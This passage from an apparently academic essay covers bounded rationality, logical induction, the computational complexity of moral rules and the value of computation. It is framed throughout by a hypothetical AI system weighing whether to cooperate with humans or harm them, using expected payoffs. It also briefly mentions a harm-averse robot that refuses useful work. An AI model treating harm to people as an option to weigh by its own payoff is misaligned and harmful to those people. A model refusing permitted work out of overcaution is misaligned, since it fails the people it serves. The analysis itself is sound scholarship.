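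West uses this idea to estimate how likely we are to change our minds. Let v be our current estimate of how much better one act is than another, and let R be the expected square of the total change that further thought would make to it. West assumes that we cannot predict the direction of the change, since otherwise we should already have made it. The chance that unlimited thought would reverse our ranking is then at most

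1 / (1 + v²/R)

When v is 3, the chance is at most 10 per cent if R is 1 and at most 50 per cent if R is 9.

The formula is correct, but we need a trustworthy value for R. West argues that we tend to think first of the considerations we judge most important, so the changes should shrink as we consider more. This is plausible for someone choosing between two research projects, but less so for the far future, where a single new idea might matter more than all the earlier ones. West acknowledges that the bound need not be small, and that the method does not test whether our information is good. The approach works best when we already have the relevant facts but have not yet combined them.

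### Credences about facts of arithmetic

Even that case is a problem for standard probability theory. An agent's credence in a statement is its degree of belief, from 0 to 1. The usual rules require a credence of 1 in every logical truth, and at least as much credence in a statement as in any statement that implies it. The axioms of arithmetic imply what the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is, so an agent that is certain of them must have a credence of 1 in the right digit and 0 in the other nine, even if it has no way to find out which digit is right.

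The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in 1967 that someone betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply with the theory of personal probability, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The theory doesn't allow uncertainty about the result of a calculation, so it can't be used to work out how uncertain an agent should be. It also assumes that agents can do every calculation it requires, including inference in belief networks, which is NP-hard.

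In the same year, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, Ian Hacking proposed the weaker requirement that a person's credences respect only the implications they have worked out. Hacking counts something as possible for a person until they know that it is false. They may know a fact, and know that it implies another, without having drawn the conclusion. A calculation can therefore change their credences, just as an observation can.

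A common argument for the usual rules is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. This is true of someone who gives each possible digit a credence of 0.1, because a person who had computed the digit could sell them nine worthless bets. But nobody who was equally ignorant of the digit would know which bets to offer. This suggests that agents with limited computation should have credences that don't let anyone with similar limits reliably make money from them.

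### A market in digits of pi

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues made this standard precise in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their algorithm sets credences by simulating a market, which would deal with the distant digit of pi as follows:

1. For every mathematical statement there is a share that pays £1 if the statement is true. The price of the share "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit is a 7" is the agent's credence that the digit is a 7.
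2. A separate program proves more theorems each day. It will eventually prove what the digit is, but only after an extremely long time.
3. The traders are programs that must work out each day's orders in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days so far. Suppose that shares in a 7 at various distant places in pi cost 5p each. One trader buys all of them. If about a tenth of these digits turn out to be 7s, its shares are worth 10p each on average and it makes a profit.
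4. Another trader watches the shares in all ten possible values of a single digit. Exactly one of them will pay £1, so if the ten together cost only 90p, it buys the whole set and is certain to gain 10p.
5. Each day the algorithm looks for prices at which the traders' combined orders would make almost no profit, whatever the truth turns out to be. Each trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices, and a theorem about continuous functions guarantees that such prices exist. Here, traders buy when the price is below 10p and sell when it is above, so it settles near 10p.
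6. The algorithm gives each trader a limited budget. Those that lose money have less effect on later prices, and those that predict well have more.
7. When the other program finally proves what the digit is, the price moves towards £1 or 0.

A trader exploits the prices if it makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues call the prices a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit them. They prove that their algorithm meets this standard and that many other good properties follow from the standard. The credence in each statement settles towards a fixed value, which is 1 if the statement has a proof and 0 if its negation does. These fixed values obey the usual rules of probability. The agent also learns to treat digits as random if no efficient trader can distinguish them from random ones.

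This also works for questions from an undecidable family. Suppose that program T never stops, but the system's axioms are too weak to prove this. Its credence that T will stop then settles strictly between 0 and 1. In the bargain over T, humans reward the system for cooperating if T ever stops. If the reward is worth 1,000 to the system and its credence is 0.03, cooperating has an expected value of 30. The system can compare this with the value of harming humans, and it doesn't need to solve the halting problem to do so.

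However, these guarantees hold only in the limit, and the standard sets no bound on how long the credences may take to become sensible. A logical inductor would still meet the standard if its prices for the first trillion days were replaced with nonsense, because a trader could make only a limited profit from finitely many mistakes. The algorithm is also far too slow to use in practice. It shows that reasonable credences about uncomputed facts are possible, but not that a particular system has them when it has to make a decision.

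### Learning which choices pay

A credence is useful to an agent only if it helps the agent choose. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer address choices directly in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option, estimates that option's reward, and then learns the reward it received but not the rewards the other options would have given.

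The agent considers hypotheses, which are efficient programs that recommend an option and predict its reward. Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent rational if it meets two conditions in the long run. First, its estimates must not be higher, on average, than the rewards it receives. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it, and may disregard it only if the rewards fall short of its predictions.

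Suppose an agent can repeatedly choose between a certain reward of 0.2 and a bet on a distant digit of pi, with a new digit each time. The bet gives a reward of 1 if the digit is a 7 and nothing otherwise. According to one hypothesis, the agent should bet and can expect a reward of 0.5. The agent bets many times, gets about 0.1 on average, and stops relying on the hypothesis. It learns to take the certain 0.2 nearly every time, although it cannot compute the digits in advance.

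The theory also covers decisions in which other agents predict the agent's choice, and it does not require the agent to know everything its own code implies. But its guarantees again apply only in the limit, so the agent may make any finite number of disastrous choices first.

It also requires repeated trials. To test the hypothesis that harming humans leads to high reward, the system would have to harm them again and again, which it cannot do if the harm is irreversible. It could test the hypothesis on smaller or simulated cases, but it would then need a reason to think those cases resembled the real one. The theory therefore explains how an agent can learn to choose without completing every calculation, but not how it can make a choice it faces only once.

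### Predicting the result without the steps

An agent that cannot compute an outcome in detail may still be able to predict the part it cares about. For example, we can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat us, even though we can't predict its moves. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that this is odd, since the result of a game follows from its moves. The rules of chess are fully known, but nobody can work out everything they imply. When a stronger player makes a move that surprises us, we learn something about those implications, and this should affect which side we expect to win.

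Chess ratings turn past results into a forecast. A player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's should score about

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game on average, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a lead of 800 points this is 0.99. The calculation takes one line, while an exhaustive search of the possible games is beyond any computer. It works because players have a record of many similar games and we know what each side is trying to achieve. A system deciding the future of humanity once would have no such record.

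Some processes seem impossible to predict without, in effect, running them step by step. Stephen Wolfram calls such processes computationally irreducible. His standard examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and its colour at the next step depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Of the 256 possible rules, some give obvious patterns, while others, such as rule 30, produce what looks like random noise from a single black cell. Wolfram argued in 1985 that many physical systems are also irreducible, which would limit what science can predict.

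Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that an irreducible system can still be predictable at a coarser scale. They grouped the cells into small blocks, gave each block a single colour, and looked at the row only once every few steps. They searched for a simple rule that the blocks followed exactly, and found one for 240 of the 256 automata. These include rule 110, which can carry out any computation, so some questions about its future are undecidable.

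Their treatment of rule 146 is easy to check. Under this rule, a cell is black at the next step if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. The patterns are usually irregular, but three cells in a row can all be black only if the five cells centred on them were all black one step earlier. Suppose we divide the row into blocks of three and call a block full if all its cells are black. A block is then full exactly when it and the block on each side of it were full three steps before. We can therefore find out whether a block will be full after three million steps without running the automaton, by checking whether it and the million blocks on each side are full now.

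We learn little from this prediction, though. Most starting rows soon have no full blocks, and the coarse description leaves out the irregular pattern in the rest. With the block sizes they tried, Israeli and Goldenfeld also found no coarse rule for 16 of the automata, including rule 30. So irreducibility does not rule out useful predictions, but the predictable features may not be the ones an agent cares about.

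Some broad outcomes of the choice between cooperating and harming are fairly easy to predict. Tarsney thinks it safe to assume that if humanity died out, the chance of another civilisation replacing it would be no more than about one in a million per year. On that assumption, a system that killed everyone could be at least 99 per cent sure that no civilisation would have replaced ours 10,000 years later. This may be enough for the system to choose if its goals depend mainly on whether a civilisation exists during that time, but if they depend on what people would have discovered or built, it needs details that this prediction leaves out.

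## Whether moral rules are easier to compute than consequences

A system that cannot predict the next ten thousand years could still follow a rule such as "do not harm humans". Many people who try to build ethics into machines assume that following rules takes less computation, because a program can look up a rule faster than it can forecast the future.

The assumption contrasts two families of moral theory. Consequentialism holds that only an act's results make it right or wrong. Its best-known form, utilitarianism, requires us to bring about as much well-being as possible. Deontology holds that whether an act is right depends on whether it obeys certain duties or rules. A third family, virtue ethics, starts from the character of the person acting.

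### What it costs to consult a rule

*On the computational complexity of ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) compares all three. It first simplifies the consequentialist's problem by assuming an oracle that gives the value of any plan's outcome in a single step. Picking the best of n acts then takes n questions. If the agent can perform several acts, their effects may combine in unexpected ways, so it has to ask about all 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets of acts. If the order of the acts also matters, four acts allow 64 plans and twenty allow about 6.6 × 10¹⁸. Choosing can therefore take too much computation even for an agent that doesn't have to predict anything, unless the values follow some pattern that lets it skip most of the plans. Without the oracle, the hardness results for belief networks and POMDPs also apply.

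A rule of the form "in situation X, do Y" takes one lookup. Stenseke points out that this works only if the agent recognises X correctly and Y is always the right response to X. The agent also needs a rule for each situation, and thirty yes-or-no facts are enough to distinguish more than a billion situations.

General rules need less memory. Under one version of the Golden Rule, an agent does only what it would accept from others. With n possible acts and p preferences, it makes about n × p checks. But a judge who would not want to go to prison could then never send anyone there. Under a better version, the agent considers the preferences of everyone affected. Ten acts, a million people and twenty preferences per person require 200 million checks, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second. The difficulty is getting evidence of what a million people want, not doing the computation.

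Some philosophers justify moral rules by the benefits of everyone following them, and such rules can be hard to find. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each person, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. Stenseke reports that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has an equilibrium that gives everyone at least a certain payoff. The problem becomes easier if people can coordinate on a shared signal, as drivers do at traffic lights.

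An agent with many rules may also have to work out what they jointly require, and how hard that is depends on the language in which the rules are written. The problem is tractable for one restricted language, PSPACE-complete for many richer ones, and undecidable for one logic about what agents bring about. Virtue ethics shifts the difficulty to learning, since a machine would have to acquire good character from examples, and an unrepresentative set could mislead it.

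Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, but the results support this only for machines that must find the best act in every situation or must follow rules as open-ended as the Golden Rule. A machine can comply perfectly with a narrow rule, such as never pressing a certain button.

### Judging a whole plan

In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel measure how much computation six moral principles require for the same task. A program receives a finished plan, a full description of the world, and a number for how good or bad each act and each fact is. It must decide whether a given principle permits the plan.

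Two familiar cases show how the principles differ. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the second, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Each survivor counts as +1 and each death as −1, so acting gives a total of 4 in both cases, and doing nothing gives −4.

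| Principle | Permits a plan if | Pull the lever? | Push the man? | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | no step is bad in itself | yes | no | one look at each step |
| Do no harm | leaving out steps, in any combination, would not remove any harm from the final state | no | no | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | no harm is a means to the goal | yes | no | co-NP-complete |
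| Double effect | no step is bad, the goal includes something good and nothing bad, no harm is a means to it, and the final total is positive | yes | no | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarianism | no reachable state has a higher total | yes | yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimov's First Law | no other plan would avoid any of the harms in the final state | no | no | PSPACE-complete |

The last principle comes from Isaac Asimov's stories, in which a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In each trolley case, this principle forbids both acting and doing nothing.

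The class co-NP contains the problems whose "no" answers are quick to check, given the right evidence. Here the evidence against a plan is a harm and a list of steps whose omission would have prevented it. A co-NP-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, so it has no efficient algorithm unless P = NP.

Checking a plan against "do no harm" takes a lot of computation because several steps can cause a harm together. Suppose a robot opens two taps, either of which would flood the basement on its own. Removing just one of these steps wouldn't prevent the flood, so testing steps one at a time would identify neither as a cause. The check has to consider combinations of steps, and a 40-step plan has about a trillion.

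Lindner and colleagues prove that no shortcut works for every plan by turning 3-SAT, the problem about switches and conditions, into a question about harm. Each early step turns on one switch, so skipping that step leaves it off. A later step removes an existing harm if the switches meet all the conditions, and the final step brings the harm back. Skipping steps would therefore avoid the harm if and only if some setting of the switches meets every condition. This is a worst-case result, and a plan with ten steps has only 1,024 combinations of steps to try.

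Checking a plan against utilitarianism or Asimov's law takes more computation than checking it against "do no harm," because it requires comparing the plan with everything else the agent could have done. For "do no harm," only parts of the plan itself need to be checked.

The deontological check takes little computation because someone has already judged each action. Lindner and colleagues assign the push a value of −1. If they had given it 0, as they did the lever, the same principle would have permitted it. For the choice between cooperating with humans and harming them, a designer could label harming as bad, and the check would take one step. But it would permit a plan that ended in people's deaths, as pulling the lever does, if none of the plan's steps were labelled bad.

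Reynolds (2005), by contrast, found in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* that consequentialism and deontology are in equivalent complexity classes, with hedonism in a lower one. Reynolds defined a condition that an act must satisfy under each theory and analysed how long it takes to test. According to Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, both consequentialism and deontology took exponential time in the worst case, which they say conflicts with the findings of Lindner and colleagues.

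The two results can both be correct, because "deontology" covers more than one computational problem. An agent can read an act's moral label in one step, but working out whether the act deserves that label may take as long as forecasting its results. Neither result shows which moral theory requires less computation without specifying what the agent already knows and what it has to work out.

### Harm in the act and harm that follows

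Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, designed a rule against harm that a planning program could apply quickly. In their example, a software robot is told to bring disk use below 90 per cent and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. To prevent this, they propose an instruction called "dont-disturb", which names a condition that no step may make false, such as "every file is either still on the disk or backed up on tape".

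Each action's description lists all its effects, and the planner compares each effect with each part of the protected condition. An action with ten effects and a condition with five parts require 50 comparisons, so a plan with 1,000 such steps requires 50,000. By contrast, there are about 10³⁰¹ combinations of steps that could be left out of a plan of that length.

When the planner finds a clash, it can often repair the plan. If deleting a file would break the rule, it can add a step that copies the file to tape first. If no repair works, it drops the action and looks for another way to carry out the order. If it finds none, it rejects the order.

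The rule forbids only new damage. If a private file was already open to everyone when the robot started, the robot doesn't have to close it. A robot can therefore obey any number of these rules by doing nothing, whereas Asimov's law can forbid every option, including doing nothing.

Weld and Etzioni assume that the robot knows everything relevant about the world, that only the robot changes it, and that the effects of every action are certain. Under those assumptions, checking each step is enough. But suppose a shop's robot hands a customer a bottle of weedkiller, and the listed effect is that the customer has the bottle. Comparing that effect with a protected condition will not reveal whether anyone will be poisoned, because that depends on what the customer does next.

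To cover later harms of this kind, the robot has to forecast. Weld and Etzioni considered making an agent prove, in a general logic of time, that each action was harmless, but rejected this as intractable. The problem remains hard even if a small risk is allowed, because deciding whether the probability of harm exceeds a threshold is NP-hard in belief networks. A duty to prevent harm by others would be even harder to carry out. Weld and Etzioni note that a robot with this duty and incomplete information might refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers.

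The rule that is easier to check can also be too strict. A robot surgeon instructed never to break anyone's skin could not make an incision. The "do no harm" principle of Lindner and colleagues depends only on the final state, so it permits a cut that the surgeon later closes, but it takes more computation to check.

A rule that is quick to check can still slow planning. Weld and Etzioni acknowledge that ruling out some actions may force the planner to search much further for a safe plan, or even search forever.

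A system choosing between cooperating with people and harming them needs only a narrow rule to exclude harming them, because the forbidden result is part of the act. But the rule doesn't guarantee that cooperating is harmless. The system might help people build something that kills millions a century later, and a rule that covered this would require the long-run calculation that using a rule was meant to avoid.

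### Rules as stored calculations

Rules can also save computation by storing the results of earlier calculations. Stenseke and Balkenius tested this with ten simulated situations, each offering several acts with results between −40 and +40 that the programs were not given in advance. One program tried every act and then searched its records for the best one each time a situation came up again. Another also tried every act, but after finding the best one in its records, it stored that act as a rule. Both ended up with the best results, and the program with rules used a twentieth as much computation as the other.

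The saving in computation depends on the same situations recurring and on being able to try every act safely. Stenseke and Balkenius recommend exploration only where no act is devastating, which rules out experiments that could cause irreversible harm.

John Stuart Mill defended utilitarianism with a similar idea in 1861. Critics had objected that people have no time to calculate an act's effects on general happiness before acting. Mill replied that sailors go to sea with the Nautical Almanac, the yearly tables of where the sun, moon and stars will be, already calculated. In the same way, he argued, people go through life with their minds already made up on common questions of right and wrong.

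Dennett (1986), in *The Moral First Aid Manual*, objects that nobody has ever calculated moral rules the way astronomers calculate an almanac. Astronomers work from a theory that almost everyone accepts, but no moral theory has that much support, and people have only guessed at which everyday rules follow from one. Dennett compares moralists to a weather bureau with a perfect forecasting program that takes a month to predict tomorrow's weather. The forecasters never use it, and instead look at the maps, consult their aching joints and vote.

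The bureau can at least find out the next day whether it was right. Dennett asks whether the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was good or bad overall, and answers that we can't yet say. A chess program can look ahead until a series of captures is over and then judge the position, but in life there is no reliable point at which to stop and judge the results. This is close to the problem of cluelessness, and more computation might not solve it.

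Dennett extends the criticism to the rivals of utilitarianism. To apply Immanuel Kant's test, you ask whether you could want everyone to act on your maxim, the rule behind your act. But any act falls under endlessly many maxims, and the test provides no method for picking one. Telling people to be virtuous "just passes the buck", because we still need to know how a virtuous person decides. Dennett concludes that "no remotely compelling system of ethics has ever been made computationally tractable" for real moral problems. His conclusion describes what philosophers had achieved by 1986 and does not rule out a tractable system. The quick deontological check is not a counterexample, because it starts from labels that someone else has to supply.

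Dennett instead wants a first-aid manual for people who have to decide in a hurry. Suppose a philosophy department must award a fellowship to the best of 250,000 applicants. All the evidence is in the files, but reading them would use up the fund. Colleagues who hear the problem tend to suggest roughly screening applicants by something easy to check, such as grades, then using a lottery to pick 50 or 100 finalists, whose files a committee reads carefully. This will probably miss the best candidate, but the department may have no better way to choose.

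The meeting that chooses such a scheme also has to end, even though its members could keep raising relevant points. Dennett argues that deliberation needs "conversation-stoppers", considerations that end a debate whatever it is about and still appeal to people who care about reasons. A flat rule against killing could do this in a machine by stopping a calculation that might otherwise keep running or produce a clever argument for killing.

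A conversation-stopper can also cut off a good objection. *For and Against Moral Conversation-Stoppers* (2018) agrees that they are useful in practice but recommends being habitually suspicious of them. We also need a standard to tell a good moral first aid manual from a bad one. *Three Tools for Moral First Aid* objects that Dennett offers no adequate ideal for measuring moral success, and proposes the philosopher John Dewey's ideal of democracy.

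### A standard of rightness and a way of deciding

Mill's reply relies on a distinction that R. Eugene Bales drew explicitly in 1971. A *criterion* of right action states what makes an act right, while a *decision procedure* is a method for choosing what to do. Utilitarianism could be true as a criterion even if nobody should decide by calculating utilities. Peter Railton developed the idea in 1984 with the "sophisticated consequentialist", who is committed to doing what has the best results but does not always decide by trying to work out what that is. A lifeguard who stopped to estimate a rescue's effect on the world's population would be too late, so diving in without the estimate is better by the consequentialist's own criterion.

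The distinction between a criterion and a procedure matters for the argument from belief networks, which assumed that a principle guides action only if we can efficiently work out what it recommends in every case. Bales would reply that hardness results count against a procedure but not against the criterion. That is correct as far as the criterion's truth is concerned, since "take whichever option is in fact better" can be the right standard for a choice even if no algorithm can apply it.

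But the critic's complaint was about guidance, and the criterion can guide us indirectly only if we find out which procedures do well by it. That again requires comparing long-run results. A system deciding whether to adopt "never harm humans" as a policy has to predict the policy's long-run results, just as it had to predict those of a single act.

Comparing procedures may still be easier. A procedure is a fixed policy, and a system with a good model of the world can estimate the policy's value by simulation even when finding the best plan is intractable. So a criterion can guide a choice between procedures without guiding every act directly. The critic's demand for an efficient answer in *every* case is also too strong, since a method that answers only some cases is still useful in those cases. For the far future, the larger obstacle is getting a good model, which simulation cannot supply.

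Some consequentialists try to make the criterion itself more practical by replacing actual results with expected ones. Fred Feldman argued in 2006 that this does not help. To apply the expected-utility version, you would have to list all your options and the probability and value of every possible outcome of each. Ten options with a thousand possible outcomes each require 10,000 probabilities and 10,000 values. Nobody works all this out before acting, and in most real cases it would be impossible.

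Feldman is right about people who try to carry out the full calculation. Sampling avoids listing every outcome, but it requires a model to sample from, and someone deciding whether to change jobs doesn't have one. A defender of expected utility can reply that it, too, is only a criterion, which people can approximate with rougher methods. But a defender of actual utility could have said the same, so practicality is no longer a reason to prefer expected utility.

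A system that gives up on calculating consequences and adopts a rule still has to choose which rule. It can't choose based only on how easy a rule is to apply, because "always harm humans" is as quick to follow as "never harm humans".

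## Deciding when to stop calculating

A system that has to choose an act, or a rule to act on, must stop calculating at some point, and it may still not know which option is better. According to premise 3, it then cannot choose, or has no justified choice. Economists and computer scientists have studied agents in this position since the 1950s, and many start by assuming that calculation uses up an agent's time or other resources.

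### The cost of thinking

The textbook rational agent compares all its options and chooses the best one, however long that takes. Simon (1953), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, instead proposed a model of choice for "organisms of limited computational ability". In the version published in 1955, he suggested that part of what we call an organism's environment may lie inside the organism. Slow thinking and a poor memory are then limits the organism has to adapt to, as it does to cold weather. The study of bounded rationality grew out of this work.

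In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished Type I rationality, the textbook kind, from Type II, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Russell and Subramanian quote this definition in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* and contrast Type II with a standard common in AI research, by which a program counts as rational if it eventually returns the choice that was right when it started. A chess program can meet that standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move.

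To apply Good's idea, an agent needs to know what a calculation is worth. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined this in 1991 as the value of computation:

VOC = E[value of the option chosen after calculating] − value of the option chosen now − cost of calculating

All the values here are the agent's own estimates. Suppose cooperating is worth 10 to the agent, while harming is equally likely to be worth 4 or 12, and a calculation would show which. Harming is worth 8 on average, so without the calculation the agent cooperates and expects 10. If it calculates first, half the time it learns that harming is worth 12 and harms, and otherwise it learns that harming is worth 4 and cooperates for 10. It therefore expects 11, a gain of 1. If calculating reduces the value by 0.4, the net gain is 0.6, so the calculation is worth doing. If calculating reduces it by 1.2, the agent loses 0.2 on average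 by calculating, so it should cooperate straight away.

A calculation has value only if it might change the choice. If harming were equally likely to be worth 4 or 9, the system would cooperate whatever it found out, so even a calculation that took very little compute would be a waste.

This directly answers premise 3. The system that skips the calculation when it would subtract 1.2 from the payoff doesn't know which option is better, but it has a reason to stop and a reason to cooperate. However, this answer requires the system to have a probability for each result. Suppose its evidence allows any probability between 0.1 and 0.7 that harming is worth 12. The gain from calculating is then anywhere between 0.2 and 1.4, so if calculating subtracts 0.4 from the payoff, the evidence doesn't settle whether to calculate. An agent with complex cluelessness about its options may be equally clueless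 about the value of thinking further.

Two calculations can also be valuable together even if neither is useful alone. Suppose harming is worth 7 on average, and each of two unknown facts raises or lowers that value by 2, with all four combinations equally likely. Working out one fact can raise the estimate to at most 9, which is still below the alternative's value of 10, so it never changes the choice. Working out both reveals a value of 11 a quarter of the time, for an average gain of 0.25. If each calculation lowers the payoff by 0.05, doing both is worthwhile, but a system that looked only one calculation ahead would never start.

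### Answers that improve with time

An agent often doesn't know how long it has to decide. For these situations, computer scientists have designed *anytime algorithms*, which can return a usable answer whenever they are interrupted and tend to return better ones if left to run. Some chess programs search one move ahead, then start again and search two moves ahead, then three, and always keep the best move from the last search they finished. This repeats little work. If each extra move multiplies the work by 30, all the earlier searches together take about 3 per cent as much work as the latest one.

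Uncertainty about the deadline can change which method is best. Russell and Subramanian give an example with three procedures:

| Procedure | Running time | Quality of its answer |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| Second | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| Third | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

If the deadline is known to be eight seconds away, an agent should run only the third procedure. Suppose instead that the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the agent gets nothing if it has no answer by the deadline. The third procedure has a 30 per cent chance of finishing in time, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The second has a 50 per cent chance and an expected value of 0.25. Running the first and then the second also has an expected value of 0.25, because the agent has a poor answer after two seconds and a better one after seven.

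Russell and Subramanian also describe a program that works for any deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, four seconds, eight seconds and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. If the deadline comes after 60 seconds, it has finished the runs of up to 16 seconds but not the 32-second one. On a machine four times as fast, it would have finished the 64-second run as well, so its answer would be at least as good as that of a program built for a 60-second deadline on the original machine. A fourfold increase in speed is enough to guarantee this for every deadline.

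An agent that compares cooperating and harming in this way always has a current favourite, so it can choose at any moment. But later answers are useful only if it hasn't yet acted. If it acts on "harm" after one second, a better answer a minute later comes too late. The program above can't decide for itself when to stop. If there is a deadline, it needs a signal that the deadline has come. If delay instead makes the outcome steadily worse, somebody has to specify how good an answer must be before the program stops.

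### Deciding how long to decide

The system in the first example had to know that calculating would gain 1 on average before it could compare that gain with what it would lose by calculating. Finding out the average gain also takes calculation, which may not be worth doing. *Why Bounded Rationality?* (Conlisk, 1996) discusses the resulting regress. If P is a decision problem, then deciding how much effort to put into P is another problem, deciding how much effort to put into that is a third, and so on without end.

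The total loss from calculating may be finite. If the calculation reduces the payoff by 0.4 and each further level reduces it by half as much as the one before, the total loss is 0.8, less than the gain of 1. But no machine can complete infinitely many levels this way, because each level takes at least one operation. The higher levels may not take less computation, either. Russell and Subramanian point out that choosing the best sequence of calculations is often harder than the original problem.

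In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) accepts that it seems inconsistent to describe an agent as limited and then assume that it picks the best way of deciding. Adding another level of choice doesn't solve this, so Lipman continues the regress through every finite level and beyond, and shows that it leads to a model of all the options as the agent perceives them, including every way of refining its perceptions. In this model the agent must choose whatever it perceives as best. Economists can therefore assume without contradiction that a limited agent optimises, but the result doesn't give a machine a procedure for working through the levels.

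In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, Mongin uses the regress to question whether an agent is rational just because it optimises. An agent could follow the best plan at one level but have no reason for choosing that level.

An agent that stops calculating for good reasons may still fail to choose the best act, which raises the question of whether it acted irrationally. For example, when calculating would lower its payoff by 1.2, our system cooperates without calculating, even though half the time harming would have been worth more to it. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* describes two ways of answering the question. One is to weaken the standard for acts, so that an act can be rational without being the best one. The other is to judge the thinking that led to the act, and to count the act as rational if the thinking was. Either view could justify the system's choice to cooperate.

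Engineers usually stop the regress early. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) studies how to divide limited computation between solving a problem and planning how to solve it, since computation used for planning is no longer available for the solution. A chess program can avoid most of this planning with a fixed limit on how far it looks ahead. Somebody chose that limit, but the program doesn't have to recalculate it before every move.

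### Judging the program

Bounded optimality makes this the general rule. Russell and Subramanian evaluate the whole program an agent runs, and not each of its decisions about what to calculate. For a machine M and a set of environments E, each with a probability, the bounded-optimal program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over all the programs l that M can run

where V is the average value of what happens when M runs the program. Any time spent calculating is already included, because the world goes on changing while the program runs. A program that thinks for too long gets a lower score, whether or not it ever considered how long to think.

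By definition, some program meets this standard. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many chess programs, although their number has about 20 million digits. At least one of them has the best average score under tournament rules. The regress does not arise because the comparison is between programs. The best program may spend some time deciding what to calculate, but only if this improves its score.

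Comparing programs can give different results from comparing acts. Two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma each gain by betraying the other, though both do better if neither does. If players with unlimited computing power know that they will play exactly 100 rounds, they have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the first. The only equilibrium is betrayal in every round. But a program with too few states to count to 100 can't wait until the last round to betray its partner. Abraham Neyman proposed in 1985, and Papadimitriou and Yannakakis later proved, that a nearly cooperative equilibrium exists if each program's number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. This result is about repeated games between players who can punish each other, so it doesn't apply to a single choice about whether to harm humans irreversibly.

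That single choice poses another problem for bounded optimality. If E contains only one environment, the best program is the one-line program that prints the better option. The standard is informative only when the program has to do well across many environments, and someone must then specify which ones and how likely each is. The computer scientist Das raises this as an open question and adds that even when we know the environments, finding the best program is usually intractable.

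So the system's choice would be justified if it came from the best program its hardware could run, even if the system hadn't worked out the long-run outcomes. But the system and its designers may both be unable to tell whether it is running that program.

### Bounded optimality in people

Psychologists have applied the same standard to the human mind. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best shortcut, or heuristic, for a situation as the one that maximises

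E[value of the result] − E[cost of the time and mental effort]

among all the heuristics a brain can carry out. Researchers start by describing the problem that some mental ability solves. They then list the basic operations the mind might use and what each costs, work out the best method, and compare its predictions with what people do. If the predictions fail, they revise the assumptions and try again.

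The method has made sense of some apparent mistakes. For example, people often seem to imagine a single outcome and act on it. According to a study by Edward Vul and colleagues that Lieder and Griffiths describe, imagining one outcome is best when acting takes no more than three times as long as imagining an outcome. The best number of outcomes to imagine rises with the stakes. If each simulated future has a 70 per cent chance of pointing to the better of two options, going with the majority of three raises the chance of choosing correctly to 78.4 per cent. The two extra simulations therefore add 0.84 on average if choosing correctly is worth 10, and 84,000 if it is worth a million. By this reasoning, a system deciding the future of humanity should calculate for a very long time, unless delay would also do great harm.

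Dennett's robots ran out of time listing irrelevant implications. Thomas Icard and Noah Goodman found in 2015 that it is often best to consider only the one to three most relevant factors.

*A resource-rational analysis of human planning* describes experiments that test how efficiently people plan by making their planning observable as mouse clicks. Participants choose a route through a network of hidden payoffs. Before setting off, they can click on any location to see its payoff, for a fee. A computer works out the best clicking strategy, including when to stop. Lieder and Griffiths report that people achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and the cost of planning, although their clicks matched the best strategy only about 55 per cent of the time. Both figures can be true because many clicks that differ from the best one are nearly as good.

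Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) ran four experiments with a similar task. People changed their planning to suit the environment, and the optimal model described their behavior better overall than any single heuristic did. They also departed from the model systematically. Callaway and colleagues think mental limits that nobody has identified yet might explain this. They may be right, but their theory is hard to refute if researchers can explain any failure by adding another limit.

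Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes go from recommending a method to claiming that people use their resources well. In their response to critics, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) describe the approach as an advance in method. The planning experiments also give some support to the claim about people, but only for small problems with clear payoffs.

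### When good shortcuts are hard to find

The most serious objection to all these proposals comes from the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues. The proposals rely on agents avoiding intractable problems by approximating or using heuristics, but van Rooij's group argues that both can be intractable too.

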